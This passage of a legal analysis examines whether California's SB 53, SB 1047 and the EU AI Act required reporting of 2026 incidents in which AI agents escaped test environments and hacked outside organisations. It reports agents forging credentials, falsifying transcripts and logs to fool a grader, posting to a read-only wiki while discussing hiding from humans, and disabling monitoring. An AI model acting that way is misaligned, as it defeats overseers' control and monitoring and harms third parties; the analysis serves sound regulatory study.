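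### Disclosures by other laboratories

Other companies then reported break-ins of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

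CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. More cases involving OpenAI emerged. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover the further incidents it described at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Cal OES does not appear to have announced a decision on any of them. Mission Local is very likely right about Anthropic's four cases. Nobody reported an injury, so only the deception category could apply, and that category does not cover an agent that breaks in without hiding anything from its developer. However, it was Anthropic that found its own models had hidden nothing from it, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no records to check that finding.

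### "Did not meet the threshold"

The state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

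The spokesperson's point is correct, since few people would want a report every time somebody steals an AI company's customer list. But in this case, hundreds of a developer's own agents escaped its controls and attacked a third party, and the agency's general remark does not explain why that doesn't require a report either.

Snow's statement is the best public evidence of how California applies SB 53, but it is not a formal ruling and does not bind a court or the Attorney General. Cal OES has published no written reasons, and in the remarks reported from the hearing, Snow did not identify which condition the incident failed to meet.

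They also do not establish what OpenAI told the state. A company may report an incident voluntarily, and the public would not see the report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company was in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities but had not specified which.

At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, called it "no secret" that no frontier company had reached SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, and said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it, according to Mission Local. A company that never files a report may still be complying if the thresholds are so high that nothing has yet crossed them.

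### How the deception category applies

The break-in caused none of the harm that three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require, which leaves the deception category.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed the incident against SB 53's reporting conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the institute LawAI in July, when only the companies' first accounts were public. They concluded that the incident might meet some of the conditions, but that it was far less clear whether it met all of them.

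They saw arguments both for and against calling the agents' actions deceptive. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But the agents may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The word "deceptive" is also difficult to apply to software, particularly if it depends on what an agent intended.

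KQED read SB 53's exclusion for evaluations as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. That exclusion alone would have meant OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment, and they saw no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company.

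Their reading fits the wording better, since the exclusion covers only the behaviour that a test is designed to elicit. KQED's reading is somewhat persuasive for the escape itself, since OpenAI was prompting its models to find complex routes of attack and they found one. It is hardly persuasive for falsified records, which OpenAI was not testing for.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, that the model must act in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. They reasoned that greater hacking ability raises the possible harm from an agent, but so do most improvements in AI models. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, which is far less harm than SB 53 describes.

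They also object to the design of the category, because it may be impossible to judge without a detailed investigation whether an agent deceived its developer or whether the incident points to greater danger. Governments require reports partly to obtain such information, yet SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on already having it. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the most important evidence on deception appeared more than two weeks after Snow gave the state's answer.

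### What the falsified logs change

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. In roughly 7% of these, agents had successfully falsified part of the record, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach. The investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original source of the transcripts.

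These findings largely resolve Arnold and Llerena's doubt about deceptive techniques. An agent that makes its record show a command it did not run has used a deceptive technique, whatever it intended. But the deception was small in scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one of the investigators describes the falsifications they saw as easily noticed trial runs. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of deception, but a few crude trials are weaker evidence of danger than a forged history that fools an engineer.

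It is less clear that the deception was "against the frontier developer" and aimed at its "controls or monitoring". The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated, so the falsification was meant for that program. Greenblatt reports that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious examples, an agent submitted a malicious change to some software under a misleading description.

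OpenAI could argue from this that the agents were cheating on a test, and that the scoring program was neither a control nor a monitor because its purpose was to measure what the models could do, not to contain them.

The argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. First, the legislature wrote "against the frontier developer", not "against a human", and a company that supervises thousands of agents must do so mostly through software. Second, transcripts are used for more than grading. OpenAI and the outside investigators both relied on them to reconstruct the attack, so an agent that falsifies one damages the developer's ability to monitor it, regardless of who the agent expected to read it. OpenAI has the better case if the word "to" in "to subvert the controls or monitoring" requires that purpose, and the state has the better case if the foreseeable effect is enough.

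OpenAI's own account may contain stronger evidence. On 13 July, agents obtained a signing key for the service that supplied their software packages and forged administrator credentials. A forged credential is meant to deceive an access control and get past it. It is debatable whether deceiving a company's computer counts as deceiving the company, but here the agents were clearly targeting one of OpenAI's safeguards rather than its test grader.

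Other facts favour OpenAI. During these tests, it was not running the monitors it uses to read agents' reasoning, so the agents had no such monitor to evade. When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring on the records, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so the agents had not hidden their plans well. However, SB 53 refers to "controls or monitoring", and the isolated environment was a control.

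The outside investigation was also limited. Nearly all the records it examined came from 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the next six days, when agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. There may have been more deception than they found, particularly in the days they did not study.

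The findings about the logs are much weaker evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. Other facts from late August are more relevant to that condition. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, persisted for days and gained administrator-level access at two companies. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. Those statements would make it harder for OpenAI to argue in court that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

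A cautious official could still reasonably decide that the incident fell short of SB 53's threshold, because stealing a credential is a long way from causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The agents were trying to get a passing mark and attacked nothing on which lives depended. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. That finding offers limited reassurance, because SB 53 also covers internal use, and the agents were running without those protections when they broke in.

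The official reading is therefore still defensible, but Cal OES now needs to give a reason for it. If Cal OES decided that there had been no deception, the August findings undermine its decision. If it relied on the exclusion for evaluations, it probably read the exclusion too broadly. If it relied on catastrophic risk, the findings about the logs hardly affect its decision.

No official appears to have publicly revisited the question. Mission Local's article, written after the findings came out, repeats Snow's conclusion and reports no change in the agency's position. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told the outlet only that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Cal OES may have reconsidered privately, or OpenAI may have filed a confidential report once it learned of the falsified records.

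### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several grounds for requiring a report.

The text of SB 1047 gives him a good deal of support. Developers of the largest models would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested, which is very close to an unsanctioned action, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The break-in easily fits both descriptions. Neither required deception or an injury, and the definition had no exclusion for evaluations.

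However, every route also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused in certain ways. OpenAI could have argued, much as under SB 53, that breaking into a software platform for exam answers is remote from a catastrophe. The state's case would have been slightly stronger than under SB 53 because the damage threshold was lower.

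SB 1047 would thus have removed the dispute over deception but not the one over risk. Wiener is probably right that a report would have been more likely under that bill, but wrong to treat it as certain. He also had an interest in the comparison, since he wrote the vetoed bill and was running for Congress at the time. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

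California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, continued to pursue the matter after the Cal OES decision. He announced a formal investigation in September. In October, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models, according to a California Department of Justice press release. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that the suit was the first by any state over the AI cyberattacks.

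Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has ruled on either claim.

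The best-known allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company admitted this figure to his office. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. In one alleged example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

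Even if Bonta proved all 80, SB 53 would not necessarily have required a report of any of them, because it makes a loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident and to stronger safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. OpenAI denies this, saying that it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

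Press accounts of the 31-page complaint describe only these two claims, and none reports an alleged violation of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law could in principle bring SB 53 into the case, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, used the law this way in an earlier suit against OpenAI, based on the state's computer-access statute (Politico, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit".

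Bonta apparently did not make an SB 53 claim, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI had no duty to report. To win such a claim, he would have to prove every condition of the deception category, and OpenAI could quote a senior state official who had already said that the incident did not qualify. A claim of public nuisance or misleading statements avoids both problems, although SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is far higher than the $2,500 he is seeking.

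Some of Bonta's allegations nevertheless resemble the conditions of the deception category. The Associated Press quotes him as alleging that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". NPR reports that the suit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. If a court accepted both points, Cal OES would find it harder to maintain that such behaviour falls outside SB 53. However, a nuisance claim does not require proof of a risk as large as the one SB 53 specifies.

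The complaint also refers to a discovery, which OpenAI reported in early October, that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This could fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does, because the target was the monitoring itself. The fit depends largely on whether the agents did this in ordinary work or only when testers invited them to, and whether they used deception or simply switched the monitoring off.

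A case could also rest on other duties in SB 53, such as the duty to follow a published safety framework, which does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. In February, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covered an accusation that OpenAI had breached this duty in connection with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's claim about misleading safety statements partly overlaps with this duty but does not rely on SB 53.

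The lawsuit may give the state more information than an incident report would have. SB 53 requires a brief report, which would not have had to mention the warning signs OpenAI's staff noticed in May. In court, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial.

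## How the European Commission handled the incidents of 2026

The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it, and it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. By early December 2026, it had not found that either company broke the AI Act, and it does not appear to have said publicly that Article 55 required a report of any particular incident. It has given no answer comparable to that of Cal OES, which told legislators that California law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

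### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about the break-ins

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before publicly acknowledging its role on 21 July. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a "notification" from the company but gave no details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

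A notification could be just an informal warning, but later accounts suggest that OpenAI also made a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, separates the incidents that OpenAI formally reported from those it did not, and puts the Hugging Face incident in the first group. Fischer and Presta (2026) also write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

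There is less evidence about Anthropic. On 31 July, the day after the company disclosed the first three of its break-ins, The Indian Express reported that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

No official appears to have confirmed a formal incident report from Anthropic. The company may have filed one in confidence, or it may have concluded that it did not have to. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, and Claude had got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, not newly discovered flaws. A company could more easily regard these cases as minor than it could an attack by hundreds of agents.

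### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. The agents stored results there, sent one another links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws.

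The agents had permission to read the wiki but not to write to it, according to Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората*. They found a type of web request that let them post anyway, and some of their messages discussed how to hide from humans. These actions were clearly unsanctioned but did little visible damage. The site was dormant, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

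OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after the researchers published their findings. It called the incident a case of misalignment, the industry's term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. Reuters had reported that the company's leadership knew about the incident weeks earlier.

On 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission was fully aware of the wiki incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI. He would not say when the report had arrived. The news agencies EFE and Reuters understood him to mean a report about the wiki incident. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported that incident.

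The AI Office probably has a formal report on the wiki, but Regnier's published words do not confirm this. He was discussing the wiki, so the news agencies' interpretation is the more natural one. But his sentence confirming the report did not name the incident, and he may have meant the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had already reported.

If OpenAI did file a report, it may have gone further than the AI Act required. Hennis, who writes for a training company, finds that none of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident clearly fits. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights law, and chatter on a dormant wiki is far from serious harm to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and because a signatory's report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the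 Code of Practice.

The Code's deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" is more likely to create a duty to report. Agents that write to a site they are only allowed to read have arguably breached its security. The damage was trivial, but there is a good case for calling the breach serious, because thousands of agents were sharing information and some were looking for ways around their restrictions.

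### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws.

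A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv's article opens by presenting this as a failure to do what EU rules require, but the spokesperson does not appear to have said so. The article also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

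If OpenAI's account is correct, it had nothing to report, because downloading public packages harms nobody. Even if the researchers are right, trying to exploit a flaw is a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of the four harms. The Code might require a report of a serious attempt, depending on how far the agents got. The lack of a formal report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke the rules. Euractiv's article also appeared only a week after the researchers' account, so OpenAI may have filed a report since.

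### Whether the law or OpenAI's choice explains the difference

If OpenAI reported the wiki incident, the AI Act gave it no reason to treat RubyGems differently. In both cases its agents used another organisation's website, researchers accused them of trying to exploit security flaws, and nobody has shown that the incident caused any of the harms the Act lists. The clearest difference is that OpenAI accepted that the wiki incident was misalignment but disputed the most serious claim about RubyGems. The wiki incident had also led members of the European Parliament to demand urgent action from the AI Office, which gave OpenAI a reason to file a report whether or not the Act required one.

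If Euractiv is right that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, the law explains much better which incidents OpenAI chose to report. It would then have reported the incident in which its agents broke into a company and took private data, but not two in which no harm is known. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which is defensible because the Act requires harm.

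In either version, OpenAI decided first whether its agents' behaviour was serious enough to report. The Commission could have publicly corrected that decision by saying the RubyGems incident was reportable. It has not done so, perhaps because it agrees with OpenAI or has not yet established the facts.

A legal duty may still affect how quickly a company reports an incident. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack within about a day of connecting its agents to it. But Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The comparison is weak, because the Hugging Face attack was much more serious and Hugging Face had already announced it. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the Australian case.

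These incidents are also a poor guide to how providers behave in general. The public knows about them because researchers, a victim or the companies themselves disclosed them, and the AI Office may hold other reports in confidence. At a meeting on 9 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but neither company appears to have said whether it reported them to the Commission. All the incidents described here happened before the Commission could fine providers, so ignoring the duty to report carried less risk.

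### Herbosch's argument

Herbosch and Hannes Bastians concluded in October that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act can produce that result in four steps, even though its wording will be the same.

**OpenAI has a duty to report under Article 55** because it provides models with systemic risk on the EU market. The duty applies regardless of where its test took place.

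**A released model took part in the break-in.** OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. The Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, but that exemption is hard to apply to a model customers can already use. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version with fewer refusals, though the Code's definition of a model includes such versions.

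**The released model contributed to the result.** OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, but an indirect contribution may be enough. If the AI Office borrowed the causation test from the draft guidance on Article 73, it would have to decide whether the harm would probably have occurred without GPT-5.6 Sol, which is unclear from public accounts.

The weakest step is the claim that the break-in was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta, citing Herbosch's article, write that the definition arguably does not cover the attack because the attack led to none of the four harms. They add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. The break-in could also qualify if the agents infringed data protection law when they obtained private data from Hugging Face. That would require evidence that the data concerned identifiable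 people, and the Commission might also expect the infringement to be on a large scale.

On this reconstruction, the most important fact is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market. If a laboratory tested only an unreleased model, and that model broke into the same platform and took the same data, the harm to the victim would be the same, but the laboratory could argue that the AI Act did not apply to the test. Whether the Act applied could therefore depend on whether the laboratory happened to include one of its released models.

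This result is hard to justify as policy. Laboratories usually test their most capable models before release, so the exemption would help them most when the danger was greatest. The argument's fourth step is also doubtful, even for Hugging Face. If a court held that a cybersecurity breach does not count unless one of the four harms follows, it would not matter whether a released model was involved.

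### Models that are not on the market

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and Article 55 applies to providers of models that have reached the market. He concludes that there is no clear channel for reporting such an incident to the AI Office.

Küsters describes the model involved as unreleased and does not address the role of GPT-5.6 Sol. This omission weakens his conclusion about Hugging Face, but not his conclusion about a future incident involving no released model.

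The Commission has offered two ways around the exemption. One is to treat a model as already on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic carried out, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this "is not enough for legal certainty". His objection is fair, because a laboratory that discovers a breakout must decide quickly whether to report it, and it helps little to know only that internal use might count.

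The other way is to consider where the effects occur. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gives Hugging Face as an example. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* similarly quotes Regnier, on the record, as saying that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control, such as a cyberattack, has consequences for the EU's internal market.

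The Act's exception for real-world testing gives this second approach some support, since an agent that attacks a live company is, from that company's point of view, operating outside the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. But the exception was presumably meant for tests that someone plans to run in the real world, and OpenAI planned to keep its test in a controlled environment. Article 2(8) also sets no condition about effects on the EU market.

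Even if the Commission overcame the exemption, it would still have to show that Article 55 requires a provider to report an incident involving a model it has not released. It has a reasonable argument when the provider already has another model with systemic risk on the market, as OpenAI does. The article requires such providers to report "serious incidents" without expressly limiting these to incidents caused by the released model, and Recital 115 mentions a model's development as well as its use. The duty would be much harder to apply to a laboratory that had never released anything in Europe.

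The Commission's political leadership expresses no such doubts. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers models' "entire life cycle", according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, say that it does not apply to research, development or testing. Neither statement binds a court. The four members want new legislation, so they have a reason to stress the gap, and the Commission has a reason to deny that its new powers are inadequate.

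The Commission's approach could change which incidents matter most, and the wiki is an example. The site was German, so an effect within the EU is easier to show than for the Hugging Face attack. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking whether that attack had affected any EU-based organisations. But harm is harder to show for the wiki. It is also unclear whether a released model was involved, since TNW found that neither OpenAI nor the Commission had addressed this publicly.

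### Requests for information and the latest position

Wilson Sonsini explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. It has broadly followed that order with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, in what Mondaq describes as two separate sets. The more than 30 companies often mentioned in news reports received requests about copyright and summaries of training data. The other set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, including outside evaluations. The Commission could send these requests without suspecting a particular company of failing to report an incident.

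Enquiries into the break-ins followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Also on 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the office had begun enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information, but she did not name the recipients. She had earlier told the Act's scientific advisory panel that the questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

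Saying that the Commission is "investigating" is accurate in the everyday sense but can mislead. Mondaq describes a request for information as a preliminary step before formal compliance proceedings, though it is binding on providers of general-purpose models. According to Hardwareluxx, the public does not know whether OpenAI and Anthropic received simple requests or formal decisions. The judgement that their documents were insufficient concerned the information they had supplied and was not a finding that either company had failed to report an incident on time.

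Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

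A formal investigation might not decide whether the break-ins were reportable. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, and Article 55 makes risk assessment a separate duty from reporting. This approach may appeal to the Commission because it would not have to prove that a cybersecurity breach without lasting damage is a serious incident. It would still have to address the exemption for testing. Fining OpenAI for poor risk assessment alone would show that the Act can apply to a test model that escapes, but would leave unclear whether companies must report such escapes.

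## Reporting deadlines and when they start to run

The fixed deadlines for a first report range from 24 hours to 15 days. They all start when the company learns of the incident, so an unsanctioned action that nobody notices can go unreported for months without anyone missing a deadline.

The deadlines below come from the Future of Life Institute's copies of Article 73 and the Code of Practice, and from the reporting section of SB 53 on the legal research site Counsel Stack.

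| Rule | What the company must report | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| Article 73 | A death | 10 days | The same |
| Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
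| Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Updates on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks | The initial report |
| Code of Practice | Final report | 60 days | The signatory resolves the incident |
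| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |

The periods in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report "immediately" once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and the time it takes must reflect the incident's severity. A firm that established on the second day that its agent had badly injured someone could be late if it waited until the fifteenth.

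The Code allows more time in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. A model provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed number of days to report.

A developer that notifies the police within 24 hours, as SB 53 requires in urgent cases, probably still has to report to Cal OES within 15 days, because the two reports serve different purposes.

A company can report before it knows everything. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report but sets no deadline for the complete one, and SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules set a deadline for each stage. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, they require a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. If an agent shut down a water company's pumps, the water company could have to send a warning within a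 day, while the agent's provider would not have to report under Article 73 unless one of the four harms followed.

### What starts each clock

It can be hard to tell when a firm became aware of a "serious incident", because the definition includes the causal link between the AI system and the harm. Suppose a software firm hears on 1 March that a patient has died, but has no reason to suspect its triage agent until 20 March. The ten days end on 11 March if knowing about the death is enough, or on 30 March if the firm must also have some reason to connect the death with its agent.

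The later date is the better reading, because a firm can hardly be aware of an incident involving its system before it has any sign that the system was involved. But once it suspects a link, investigating further does not postpone the deadline. For deaths, Article 73 requires the report as soon as the provider "suspects" that its system was the cause, which is a lower standard than reasonable likelihood.

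A harm that builds up gradually may have no obvious starting date. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the Commission's draft assumes a single occurrence, and their objection has some merit. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects six women a day, its provider has to decide when the discrimination became large enough to report.

The Code is clearer about causation. Its deadlines start to run when the signatory learns, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved in the incident. Knowing about the incident alone is not enough.

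SB 53 does not define "discovering". The word could mean learning the facts or concluding that they meet the legal definition. The first reading makes more sense because it gives the developer 15 days to do its legal analysis. Under the second, a developer could postpone the deadline by delaying that analysis.

A provider covered by Article 73 may also have a practical reason to report early, because it must tell the authority before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among such alterations, so a provider that wants to patch its agent immediately may have to contact the authority first.

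### When an agent's action comes to light late

Suppose the clinic's office agent cancels a week of appointments on 1 June 2027, and a patient who missed a check-up enters intensive care on 14 June. The clinic assumes a receptionist cancelled the appointments. On 20 July a technician reads the agent's log and sees that the agent acted without permission. The clinic tells the laboratory that made the model on 22 July.

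Under the Code, the laboratory has until 6 August to report. SB 53 sets the same deadline if the case counts as a loss of control. A report filed that day would be on time, although it would arrive 66 days after the agent acted.

The laboratory may have had a record of the model's requests and answers on its own servers since 1 June without necessarily knowing what the record contained. Even an engineer who read it might have assumed that the clinic had asked for the cancellations. Someone had to compare the record with the clinic's instructions before the action looked like an incident.

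None of the texts addresses whether an automated alert that nobody reads counts as awareness. If it did, companies would have to staff their monitoring properly or risk missing deadlines, but they would also have a reason to set up fewer alerts.

Late discovery is a particular problem for SB 53's deception category because the developer has to discover the deception, and that will take longer the more convincingly an agent falsifies its log.

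### Whose knowledge counts

A deployer will often notice an incident before the provider does. The 15-day deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, and this wording can be read in two ways.

Suppose the supermarket chain notices on 1 March 2028 that its recruitment agent has sent thousands of discriminatory rejections. Under the Commission's draft, the chain has 24 hours to tell the start-up that built the agent, but it waits until 22 March. If the start-up's reporting deadline runs from when the chain found out, the report was due by 16 March, before the start-up had heard anything. If it runs from when the start-up found out, the report is due by 6 April.

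The later date is very likely right. Article 73 uses the same phrase to describe who may submit an incomplete first report, and there it can only mean a deployer that is doing the reporting itself. The deployer's knowledge should therefore start the clock only when the provider's duties have passed to it. This is fair to the start-up, although it means that a slow deployer can delay the provider's report by weeks. (If the rejections had gone to applicants in several member states, they might be a widespread infringement, and the limit would be two days.)

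Under the Code and SB 53, a customer's or victim's knowledge of an incident does not start the reporting period until it reaches the developer. A report from a member of the public to Cal OES does not count as discovery by the developer either.

The texts also do not specify whose knowledge counts inside a company. At OpenAI, one team saw forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and the on-call staff decided the test did not have to stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July.

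If a rule counted only senior managers' knowledge, companies would have an incentive to keep bad news from them. Counting everyone's knowledge is also a problem, because a junior engineer may see one odd log entry and have no way to tell what it is part of. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

### The Hugging Face dates

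If every rule applied to the break-in and made it reportable, the Code would allow five days to report it, the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 would allow 15 days, as would Article 73 if the harm was an infringement of data protection law. The table applies these limits in calendar days, counted from the day after each event, with no extension for weekends.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Last day under the Code | Last day under Article 73 or SB 53 |
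|---|---|---|---|
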